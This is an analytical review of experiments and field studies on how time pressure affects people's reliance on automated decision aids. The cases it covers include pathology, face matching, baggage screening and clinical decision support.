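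The rise in the reliance score under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55, is more informative than the score's level. Some of the rise probably reflects a real increase in the aid's influence. Haste also makes estimates less steady, which can raise the score even for a pathologist who ignores the aid. If that pathologist's errors grew by 13%, as the unaided errors did here, the score would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.51, though it could rise more if haste mainly makes people less consistent from one round to the next. The size of the overall rise is uncertain, since results from 28 people are compatible with anything from about 0.02 to 0.10.

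### Crossing the line that matters

A few percentage points of error matter little to the patient unless they move the estimate across the minimum that a test requires. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

Participants switched from their own side of the threshold to the aid's in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates (12%). This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. By this measure, following the aid did slightly more harm than good, even though the aid reduced the average error.

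The papers report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is 38 harmful switches out of 560 estimates. Some of those switches may have had nothing to do with the aid, because an estimate near the 25% threshold can cross it by chance on a second reading. On the other hand, many of the 560 estimates could not have involved a harmful switch, because the aid was right or the person had been wrong from the start. The face-matching experiment left such cases out, so the 7% isn't comparable to the 31% to 45% of right answers that people there gave up when the advice was wrong.

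Of the harmful switches, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it. These numbers are too small to show that time pressure makes no difference, since they are compatible with a true rate under pressure anywhere from about half to nearly twice the unhurried rate.

The evidence that pressure made these mistakes more severe is also weak. The final estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 and 17 points, and a gap of 8 points between two sets of 19 cases could easily arise by chance. So could the difference between the reliance scores in these cases, which were 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. Rosbach and colleagues ran no significance tests on these cases because there were so few, and wrote only that pressure "appeared" to increase the severity of the bias.

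### Three papers, one experiment

The three pathology papers analyse the same data. *Stuck on Suggestions* is openly an extension of the first paper. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports the same 31 people who started and 28 who finished, the same 20 images and the same test statistic for the rise in reliance. The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 is therefore a single finding, and nobody has yet replicated it with other pathologists.

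*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* is about confirmation bias, here meaning a tendency to accept a wrong recommendation more readily because it resembles one's own mistake. The researchers selected cases in which the first estimate, the aid and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. For each point of initial disagreement with the aid, people's final estimates differed from the aid's figure by 0.65 points without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The researchers concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken the bias.

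But a person with no confirmation bias could produce the same figures. Someone who always moves 35% of the way towards the aid, however much they disagree with it, ends up 0.65 points away from it for each point of initial disagreement. Moving 44% of the way leaves 0.56 points. The apparent weakening of confirmation bias may therefore just be the increase in reliance, measured in another way.

The researchers added a second analysis because fixed weights could mimic confirmation bias. When the aid's figure was close to a mistaken first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the aid's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the person's own estimate had 0.25. When the aid's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. This analysis is a better test of the bias, but the researchers didn't run it separately for hurried and unhurried estimates, so it can't show how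 haste affects the bias.

*Stuck on Suggestions* also divides participants into four levels of experience. Reliance scores were 0.06 lower with each step up, a difference about as large as the effect of the countdown, though only two people were in the lowest group. Participants also relied slightly less on the aid for images where they had been confident in their first answer, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale. This pattern was stronger in face matching, where people gave way to the aid roughly three times as often when guessing as when sure. Higher confidence in the assisted answer went with higher reliance, perhaps because ending up close to the aid's answer made people feel more certain.

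### Emergency decisions and language models

Doctors have also worked under time pressure with aids that don't analyse images. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. Participants listened to a report of about a minute and a half on each patient and had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended. For half of the 12 patients, a simulated aid gave recommendations at the end of the report, 75% of which were correct.

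With these recommendations, the clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without any aid. But part of this advantage can't have come from the recommendations. When the clinicians chose their final answer while the report was still running, they were right 64% of the time if a recommendation was to follow, compared with 56% if there was no aid. In a third of the cases, they answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

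Those who stayed seldom changed their answers. The published counts imply that when the aid contradicted an answer already given, participants switched to correct advice in 15 of 66 cases and to wrong advice in 2 of 31. That is an adoption share of 18%, lower than the share of about 29% in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. Everyone worked with a countdown, so the experiment can't show whether the share would have been different without one. It does show that people in a hurry can still largely stick to their own answers, though the time limit may have been fairly generous, because participants ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions.

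Physicians deferred to wrong advice much more often in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). In that study, 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's right answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and its wrong answer in 35% of the cases where they had been right. They accepted wrong advice 8% of the time without a supporting citation and 65% of the time with one. The countdown's effect on the pathologists is small by comparison, so comparing hurried doctors in one study with unhurried doctors in another would reveal almost nothing about the effect of haste.

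*The PERFORM Study* varied the time available, but it compared doctors with language models instead of having them work together. On obstetrics and gynaecology cases, a time limit cut the accuracy of resident doctors from 73.2% to 49.6%, and that of the models from 76.9% to 67.5%. If the residents had seen the models' answers and accepted them in half of all disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by about 2 points without the time limit and 9 points with it. A time limit can therefore make an aid far more useful to doctors, even when the aid becomes less accurate and the doctors are no more willing to accept its advice.

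### How experts respond without a deadline

Time pressure can increase reliance on an aid only if reliance is not already near its maximum, and experiments without a deadline differ widely in how much reliance they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated aid. The aid's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. With accuracy already so low, time pressure could hardly have made the inexperienced readers much more susceptible to wrong advice.

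Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. These radiologists could have relied on the aid much more, and might have benefited from doing so.

Individuals differ just as much. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays after seeing advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. About 28% of the radiologists got both of those wrong, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Some would no doubt have made the same mistakes without advice, but a group of 28 experts could easily contain an unusual share of people who tend to follow an aid or to resist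 it. The pathology experiment compared each person with and without the countdown, so such an imbalance couldn't create a false effect of pressure, but it could make the effect larger or smaller than it would be among pathologists in general.

Researchers sometimes cite time pressure to explain results even though they didn't vary it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, roughly one in five manipulated mammography cases led to a biased decision even when heatmaps showed what the aid had responded to. The researchers suggested that readers may have misread the heatmaps, given too much weight to the aid's confidence, or relied on mental shortcuts under time pressure. Time pressure may well have contributed, but the pathology experiment only modestly supports that explanation.

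### Countdowns and caseloads

Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit for each slide. The difference could matter because disagreeing with an aid takes time. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites a study by Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists took an average of 89 seconds when they correctly overruled a wrong suggestion, compared with 79 seconds overall, though harder cases may account for part of the gap. A radiologist with a pile of cases can make up the extra 10 seconds later, so experiments with a time limit for each case may exaggerate how often hurried experts would defer to an aid at work. They could also understate it, because a caseload lasts for hours and may wear people down in a way that ten timed images don't.

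A fixed countdown also puts more pressure on slower readers. Some visual search researchers avoid this by basing each participant's limit on their speed when untimed, as *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes. The pathologists all had the same 10 seconds, which may have changed how the slower ones used the aid but barely affected the fastest.

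## Experiments that change how advice is given

If time pressure increases reliance on an aid through some change in the person, it should do so however the advice is given. But if the effect depends on how the advice is given, designers could let people work fast without making them defer more to the aid. The two luggage experiments gave some hint of this, but neither compared advice given before the inspection with advice given after it. A stronger test randomly assigns people to both a way of receiving advice and a level of time pressure.

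### Medicine for aliens

Swaroop and colleagues did this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed a sick alien's symptoms and the rules for treating it, and participants chose one of five medicines. They had to chain rules together. For example, brain fog might imply low blood pressure, which together with thirst, migraine and bloating might call for tranquilizers. The best medicine scored one point and an acceptable one scored half a point. The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always following it would have scored 0.70 on average. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its recommendation, which made the advice quick to check.

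One group worked alone, one saw the advice together with the puzzle, and one had to answer before seeing the advice. A fourth, mixed group got one of these three treatments at random on each puzzle. To create time pressure, one timer counted down the session. Another showed the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out, but participants could keep working.

In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online each worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timers. "Over-reliance" in the table is the share of the aid's wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

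| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Judgment-first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with an aid did not differ significantly in score, speed or over-reliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other two groups and over-relied more, yet their scores were about the same. Their over-reliance rose significantly, from 41% to 59%.

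That extra reliance led to higher total scores. In 20 minutes, a person gets through about 29 puzzles with advice first, at 41 seconds each, but only about 22 with judgment first, at 55 seconds each. Multiplying by the average scores gives roughly 22 points for advice-first and 17 for judgment-first, compared with 14 for people working alone. However, this comparison overstates the benefit of advice-first, because half of the aid's errors still earned half a point, while a border officer who accepts a wrong "same person" gets no partial credit.

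### Did the arrangement make the difference?

Like the agreement fraction, the over-reliance measure includes answers that participants would have given without the aid. Time pressure cut the score of people working alone from 0.66 to 0.51, so some of the rise in over-reliance may come from extra mistakes that happened to match the aid's.

The judgment-first group is a useful comparison because extra mistakes should affect it too. Over-reliance rose by 18 points with advice first and by 8 with judgment first. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 8.5, calculated from the published figures, so it could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed significantly only with timers, but that alone doesn't show that haste affected them differently.

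The mixed group provides stronger evidence that the arrangement matters. Its over-reliance fell by 6 points under pressure, while the advice-first group's rose by 18, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. Without timers, people in the mixed group over-relied on advice-first puzzles significantly more than people who always saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on advice they get only some of the time. The difference disappeared with timers. They suggest that pressure had already raised over-reliance, so scarcity could not raise it further.

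Their earlier experiment, with 159 people, does not show the same contrast. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timers and no timers. Over-reliance was 5 points higher with timers in both the advice-first and judgment-first groups, and 6 points higher in the mixed group. The advice-first rise was not significant (p = 0.13).

The alternating shifts may have hidden a larger effect. People who started without timers were slow in their first shift, but after working with timers they stayed quick even without them. In the aerial surveillance experiments, too, people who began under time pressure kept using the aid in the same way afterwards. Comparing the same person's hurried and unhurried shifts therefore understates the effect of time pressure, which is why Swaroop and colleagues used separate groups the second time. The same problem could affect any experiment that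 alternates time limits, including those on faces, luggage and pathology.

Time pressure probably increases people's reliance on advice they see before answering. The evidence that this effect is smaller when they answer first is suggestive at best.

### Some people over-rely whatever the clock

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants with an aid into an over-relying half and the rest. People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers, so over-reliance depends partly on the person. Short questionnaires on personality and on how much people enjoy thinking did not significantly predict it, so a designer would have to observe someone at work to learn whether they over-rely.

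The less reliant half of participants scored higher than the aid alone and higher than people working without it. That is partly true by definition, because people who accept fewer bad recommendations make fewer mistakes. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their behaviour in the first half of the session and measured their scores in the second.

In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first, though answering first took them longer. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. The other half gained little from answering first and usually took longer. This suggests that a system could make over-reliers answer first when a case looks hard, and show careful users the advice immediately.

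The figures for over-reliers rest on few answers. At 54 seconds per puzzle, each person saw only three or four hard puzzles of each kind, and the group had about 23 over-reliers, so each percentage comes from perhaps 85 answers. The assistance was also random rather than adapted to each person. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Noti and Chen that did adapt the advice, on predictions of whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants saw the aid's recommendation only when the aid was more likely to be right than they were. Accuracy improved, but there was no explicit time pressure.

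### Hurrying the first answer or the revision

When people give their own answer before seeing advice, a designer can separately limit the time they have to form that answer and the time they have to revise it. Swaroop and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cao and colleagues that tested both limits. Less time to look before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, but less time to revise the answer after seeing the advice usually reduced reliance.

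Anchoring could explain this. People often start from the first answer available and adjust away from it, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. Time pressure should therefore increase reliance on the aid when people see its advice first, and keep them closer to their own answer when they answer before seeing the advice.

The luggage experiments fit this account poorly. If time pressure had made people rely more on advice that came first, a highly reliable aid should have protected them in that arrangement too. Perhaps the advice was easier to neglect in those experiments than in the logic puzzles, where people spend most of a minute on each puzzle and a written recommendation with a reason is hard to overlook.

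Anchoring also helps in interpreting the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, who put time pressure only on viewing the faces before the first answer. Cao and colleagues found no consistent effect of time pressure at that stage. If passport officers have to answer, read the aid's result and confirm within a few seconds, time pressure could make them stick to their first answer more often, and the aid would correct fewer of their mistakes.

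### Faces without a clock

In face matching, the comparisons between ways of giving advice tested people who were not under time pressure. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* includes one that tested the judgment-first procedure before using it with timed displays. Seventy-four people answered, saw the decision of a 95% accurate aid and answered again. They were compared with 74 people randomly selected from an earlier study, who had seen the aid's decision together with the faces.

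The thesis predicted that people who answered first would gain less from the aid but overrule more of its errors. Instead, assisted accuracy was similar in both groups. When the aid was wrong, people who had answered first were right 64.5% of the time and the others 68.2%. This difference is the opposite of the prediction but well within chance, since each person saw at most four wrong decisions from the aid. The groups also came from separate studies, so the result can't rule out a modest effect of order.

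Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In their last experiment, 86 people each judged 40 pairs of faces alone, 40 with the aid's answer beside the faces and 40 with advice that appeared only if their first answer differed from the aid's. Participants knew the aid could be wrong but not that it was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also make people reject more correct advice.

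The conclusion depends on the denominator. People rejected correct advice 41% of the time when it appeared after a disagreement, but answered against it only about 6% of the time when it appeared beside the faces. The second figure is bound to be low because most of the advice beside the faces agreed with what people would have said anyway. A fairer comparison uses shares of all cases, including those in which no advice appeared.

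| Share of all cases | Advice beside the faces | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person made the aid's mistake alone and saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Right final answers | 92.3% (calculated) | 93.2% |

By this count, people rejected correct advice in fewer cases when the aid advised them only after disagreeing with their answer. Their final answers also repeated the aid's errors more often, in 2.8% of all cases instead of 2.1%. Over-reliance appears to fall because the aid gives no advice when it and the person make the same error, so that error isn't counted as accepted advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

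The experiment also measures the adoption share directly, because advice appeared only when person and aid disagreed. The share was 44%, compared with about 29% in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. People discriminated well between right and wrong advice, switching in 59% of disagreements where the aid was right but in only 16% where it was wrong. They also felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

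Other experiments that asked for a judgment before giving advice allow a rough comparison. In the thesis experiment without time limits, people gave up about 18% of their right first answers when the aid was wrong, close to the 16% in Kokje and colleagues' experiment. In the timed experiment by Hua and colleagues, people gave up 31% even with the longest display. Harder faces are a more likely reason for that gap than haste. The faces also disappeared, which may have contributed, but they disappeared in the thesis's timed experiment too, where the faces were easier, and people switched less often there than in the untimed one.

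Showing advice only after a disagreement could save time in hurried work. Person and aid disagreed on about 15% of pairs, so people could finish the other 85% without a second decision. But haste would also lead people to make more of the same mistakes as the aid. In this experiment, people made 26% of the aid's mistakes themselves, so both were wrong in 1.9% of all cases. If haste raised that 26% to 40%, both would be wrong in 3% of cases, and no advice would appear in any of them.

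### Advice on request

People can also choose whether to see the aid's advice. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people saw the advice beside the faces for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it on 27% of those remaining pairs. They agreed with the advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

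People who asked for a recommendation that turned out to be wrong did no better than people who saw it automatically. When people didn't ask, they did better if the aid was wrong, but if it was right, they made mistakes that it would have corrected. Overall accuracy was about the same as with automatic advice. When the aid was right, accuracy was slightly lower if people had to ask (p = 0.049), so here people did lose some of the benefit of correct advice, mainly by never seeing it.

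Another experiment, with 77 people, always showed the aid's answer ("match" or "mismatch") and let participants request its similarity score for the two faces. They did so on 13% of pairs, more often when the aid was wrong (20%) than when it was right (12%). Those who requested the score then followed the aid less. People seem to have asked for advice when they had no firm opinion, and for the score when they already doubted the advice. Seeing the score did not significantly help them reject wrong advice. When the aid was right, they were less accurate if they had seen the score, but they may have requested it on the pairs that confused them.

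When people have to request an aid, time pressure can also affect whether they request it. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied this long before the face-matching work, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned a missile strike by matching missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or request an automatic plan, which always met the basic requirements but was usually not the best available.

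Participants had five minutes for each plan. In the high-pressure version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of calling the aid more often were twice as high in this version, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.4. Overall performance did not change significantly, and neither did participants' most common sequences of actions.

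With only 16 people in the analysis, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A more basic problem is that the new orders both shortened the time available and created a second planning job, which gave participants another reason to call the aid. Boussemart and colleagues checked that participants behaved alike in the first three and a half minutes. That shows that the two versions started out equally difficult, but it doesn't separate the effect of the shorter deadline from that of the extra work.

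Participants could call up the aid's plan and then change it. The best performer under high pressure did this, judging the automatic plan good enough and then improving it by changing a pair of assignments. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the aid when the orders changed but had been too stressed to think of it. Some had refused to use it at all because they knew its plans were not optimal. A deadline can therefore stop people from consulting an aid they would have been glad to have used, especially if they have not practised with it. Advice that appears automatically avoids this problem, but it also reaches people who would do better without it.

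### Showing the aid's reasons

Explaining an aid's advice might help people judge when to follow it, provided they have time to read the explanation. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions, with either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each of the aid's recommendations. The researchers also varied the aid's transparency, meaning how much it showed about the basis for its advice.

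With 12 seconds, participants accepted and rejected advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. When the aid was more transparent, they used it more accurately and trusted it more, but transparency did not reduce the harm from time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as people detecting the aid's errors less often under time pressure. Haste may have made people accept more recommendations of every kind, or it may have made them worse at telling right ones from wrong. The result fits either explanation, because a person with half the time to check a recommendation will miss more errors even with no greater wish to defer.

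Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack, with and without advice that appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. They report that the type of scenario affected how often participants attacked, but they report no such effect for the advice or the time limit. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had the aid and when they had less time. The paper doesn't report what share of the recommendations participants followed, so their lower sense of responsibility isn't evidence of greater reliance on the aid.

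Experiments that varied transparency but not time pressure give mixed results. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that greater transparency made people use an aid more accurately and reach correct decisions faster. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, which also used a vehicle-assignment task, greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate. Participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small penalty, and those with the more transparent aid checked less often. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

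An explanation helps a hurried person most when checking it is faster than solving the problem. The alien puzzles met that condition because participants could check a named symptom at a glance. A similarity score for two faces gives people nothing to check.

### Which designs faced the clock

Researchers have varied both time pressure and the order of advice in logic puzzles, and both time pressure and transparency in a vehicle-assignment task. The luggage experiments tested both orders under time pressure but did not compare them directly. The strike-planning study tested advice given on request, but it did not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the extra work. None of these experiments used faces or medical images.

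All other conclusions about hurried users are inferred from studies of people who had time to spare. These include tests of giving advice only after a disagreement, showing similarity scores on request, and the direct comparison of advice-first and judgment-first orders in face matching. Each design adds a step, such as pressing a key, reading a number or answering twice, and people facing a deadline may skip it. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups that judge the same face pairs with the same aid. The groups would see the advice before or after making their own judgment, with or without a time limit on the whole decision. Other participants would have to judge the same pairs without the aid, with and without the time limit, to provide a baseline for the advice-first groups.

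## Professionals and systems in use

Most people in the experiments on time pressure were students or volunteers with nothing at stake. The pathologists were professionals, but no patient was waiting for their answers. Studies of professionals at work add training, real equipment and real consequences, but they are usually harder to interpret than experiments. Researchers don't assign busy hours at random, so the bags or patients that arrive in a rush may differ from those that arrive in a quiet hour. Often, nobody knows the right answer either. If a screener and an aid both clear a bag, it goes on the plane and nobody finds out whether they were wrong.

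### A frame in the wrong place

Airport explosives detectors draw a red frame around anything in an X-ray that might be explosive. They don't detect guns or knives, but they sometimes frame a harmless object in a bag that contains one. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* with 112 certified screeners from an international airport, and analysed the results of 99 of them.

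Each screener judged 534 bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated detector drew a frame around 48 of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms. One group saw all the false alarms on harmless bags, another saw them all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a mixed group saw half of each kind.

Screeners in the two groups with misplaced frames missed more knives, by roughly 8 percentage points. Guns, which are easier to see, were less affected. Misplaced frames appeared on only half of the knife images in the first group, where every wrong alarm was of this kind, and on a quarter in the mixed group. If these frames caused the whole loss, detection on the affected images fell by about 16 points in the first group and 32 in the mixed group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the first group could learn to keep searching after dismissing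 a wrong alarm, because every wrong alarm came with a weapon. This would explain why the mixed group did no better despite seeing fewer misplaced frames.

The screeners accepted correct alarms far more often than wrong ones and recognised most of the misplaced frames, so they were not simply believing the detector. But a screener could correctly decide that the framed object was not a bomb and then clear the bag with the knife still in it. An adoption share would count that as overruling the aid. It is still automation bias in the sense of missing a problem that the aid did not flag, because the frame influenced the search even when the screener rejected the alarm.

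Missing frames did less harm. Screeners found 90% to 93% of all bombs, although the detector framed only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed.

This experiment measured reliance but did not vary time pressure. Everyone had 15 seconds per bag, a limit that many airports use, and screeners typically took about 3.4 seconds when the bag contained a bomb. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar average of 3 to 5 seconds per image at busy checkpoints. Rieger and colleagues treated a 5-second limit as high pressure in their luggage experiment. That limit might hardly hurry a professional, although their participants also had to uncover the image piece by piece.

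### Do professionals defer more than students?

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Half of each group had an aid that never missed a weapon but raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object. Screeners relied on the aid more than students by two measures. They agreed with it 76% of the time when it reported a weapon, compared with 58% for students, and they also agreed more often than students when it reported none.

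Results from the groups without the aid suggest another explanation. Their average sensitivity and response criterion imply that unaided screeners reported about 76% of the weapons and stopped 6% of the harmless bags, while students reported 48% and stopped 11%. If 75% to 80% of the flagged bags contained a weapon, these rates predict how often each group would have agreed with the aid without seeing its advice.

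| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "target" on flagged bags, with the aid | 76% | 58% |
| Expected on the same bags without the aid | About 60% | About 40% |
| Answered "no target" on cleared bags, with the aid | 96% | 88% |
| Expected on the same bags without the aid | About 94% | About 89% |

Screeners agreed with the aid more often than students did, mainly because they were better at finding weapons. The gap between the two groups is about as large in the expected figures as in the actual ones. The aid's alarms made both groups more likely to answer "target", by roughly the same amount, and its "no target" messages had little visible effect on either group.

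The aid did not significantly improve the screeners' sensitivity, which was 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. It lowered their criterion, so they found more weapons but also stopped more harmless bags. Students' sensitivity rose from 1.15 to 1.49. Three of the 15 screeners who could use the aid kept it switched off throughout.

This study measured time pressure only through participants' ratings. Everyone had 20 seconds per bag and a visible countdown, but screeners rated the time pressure between 6 and 7 on a 20-point scale, while students rated it about 12. A deadline that makes students rush may therefore affect professionals much less, and giving both groups the same time limit does not put them under the same pressure.

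Newer aids also mark guns and knives. CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening, has run an eye-tracking experiment on whether screeners search less carefully with such a system and perform worse when it misses a threat, but has not yet published the results. The manufacturer Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that its system had received European certification, which it says clears the way for "alarm-only screening", in which screeners would look only at the bags that the software flags. A knife that the software missed would get through without a screener making any decision about the bag, so no one would have relied on a recommendation.

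### Queues at the checkpoint

*At Busy Airports, Only Laptops Go Through Security Screening Quickly* (2007) describes a study in which University at Buffalo researchers made more than 40 trips to a mid-sized airport to compare queue length with the time screeners spent on each item. When queues were long, screeners sped up on laptops but not on carry-on bags or on the bins for coats and keys. The effect was small. The study directly measured time pressure at work, but not reliance on automated aids or how many threats the screeners missed.

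Later work sometimes overstates this result. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that long queues make screeners inspect bags faster, without mentioning that the effect was limited to laptops.

Airports can partly measure how often screeners miss weapons, because their software inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Latscha and colleagues compared screening at the checkpoint with screening in a quiet room elsewhere, using two years of these tests, with 642,035 images and 1,482 screeners. The same screeners worked in both places, and they detected 1.14 percentage points more of the weapons in the quiet room, which amounts to 8.7% fewer misses.

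Screeners were faster when they found a weapon and slower when they missed one in the quiet room than at the checkpoint. Latscha and colleagues think the screeners' criterion for stopping a bag may have shifted. Stopping a harmless bag at the checkpoint delays passengers the screener can see waiting, so the screener may want more evidence first. Hurried participants in the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues shifted in the same direction. With an automated aid, a screener who wanted more evidence would accept "no threat" messages more readily and alarms less readily. Haste would then increase reliance on the "no threat" messages and reduce reliance on the alarms, and an average over all bags could hide both changes.

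Detection also fell slightly as screeners handled more bags per minute. In the statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in this rate lowered the share of weapons found by about 0.2 points. In the laboratory, cutting the time limit from 10 seconds to 5 had lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points. Unlike participants with a fixed limit, working screeners can take longer over a difficult bag.

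Fatigue may matter more than speed alone. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study at another airport, in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour without a break. The share of test weapons they found stayed stable at low and average loads but fell during the session at high loads, as screeners inspected bags faster and sent fewer to be searched by hand. Buser and colleagues also cite Meuter and Lacherez, who found a similar decline at rates above 5.4 images per minute, with detection dropping from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

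Some of the "high load" in these figures may be a result of haste instead of its cause. Latscha et al. and Buser et al. both calculated load from the number of images a screener had inspected in a given time. That number rises when the line of bags is long, but also when a screener decides to look less carefully.

Buser and colleagues interpret the faster inspections as a way of saving mental effort, and they mention earlier studies in which people relied more on automation when their workload was high. Their own data can't confirm this for baggage screening because, like Latscha and colleagues, they did not analyse how screeners responded to an aid. Some of these studies of professional screeners measured reliance without varying time pressure, while others measured queues or workload but not reliance. Airports could study reliance and time pressure together by recording the detector's alarms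 alongside the test weapons and queue length.

### At an automated border gate

The experiments on face matching with an aid tested students and other volunteers, so they can't show how often border officers overrule a facial recognition system, or whether a long queue changes that. Officers also use such systems differently from how the volunteers used the aid, which could reverse the effect of time pressure.

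An automated gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport. If they match and the other checks find no problem, the gate opens. Otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer. The officer therefore sees a selected group of cases, and the aid has made the same recommendation in nearly all of them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 10,000 travellers carry someone else's passport, and that the gate stops 9 of them along with 3% of the genuine travellers. It then sends the officer 9 impostors and about 300 genuine travellers. Although the gate is correct for about 97% of all travellers, its "no match" result is wrong for about 97% of the people the officer sees.

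Officers therefore routinely overrule the gate. They aim to process most passengers within 25 minutes, and an officer in a hurry might wave people through after a brief look. That officer would be relying less on the gate, and the danger would be ignoring its few correct warnings. In the laboratory, by contrast, half of the pairs typically showed different people, and an accurate aid was usually right whether it answered "same" or "different".

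The tenth impostor passes through the gate without being checked by an officer. This is a system error rather than an instance of reliance, as when software clears a bag on its own. If an officer instead watches the results from several gates on a screen and can intervene before the doors open, distraction would lead the officer to accept every match by doing nothing. Time pressure could therefore increase reliance on "match" results while reducing reliance on "no match" results.

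A border agency could measure this by comparing how officers handle rejected travellers in short and long queues. It would also have to send test travellers through with other people's passports, because a successful impostor leaves no record of the mistake.

### What busy clinicians describe

Interviews can show how people fit an aid into a busy working day, but they don't measure reliance or time pressure. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that used software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software analyses patient records, not images, and raises an alert that a clinician then evaluates.

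Doctors said that an alert made them consider sepsis but that they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with it. Several worried about others' reliance on such tools, and one had seen colleagues "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do". People may well describe their own reliance less accurately than other people's, so neither account shows how often doctors defer to the tools.

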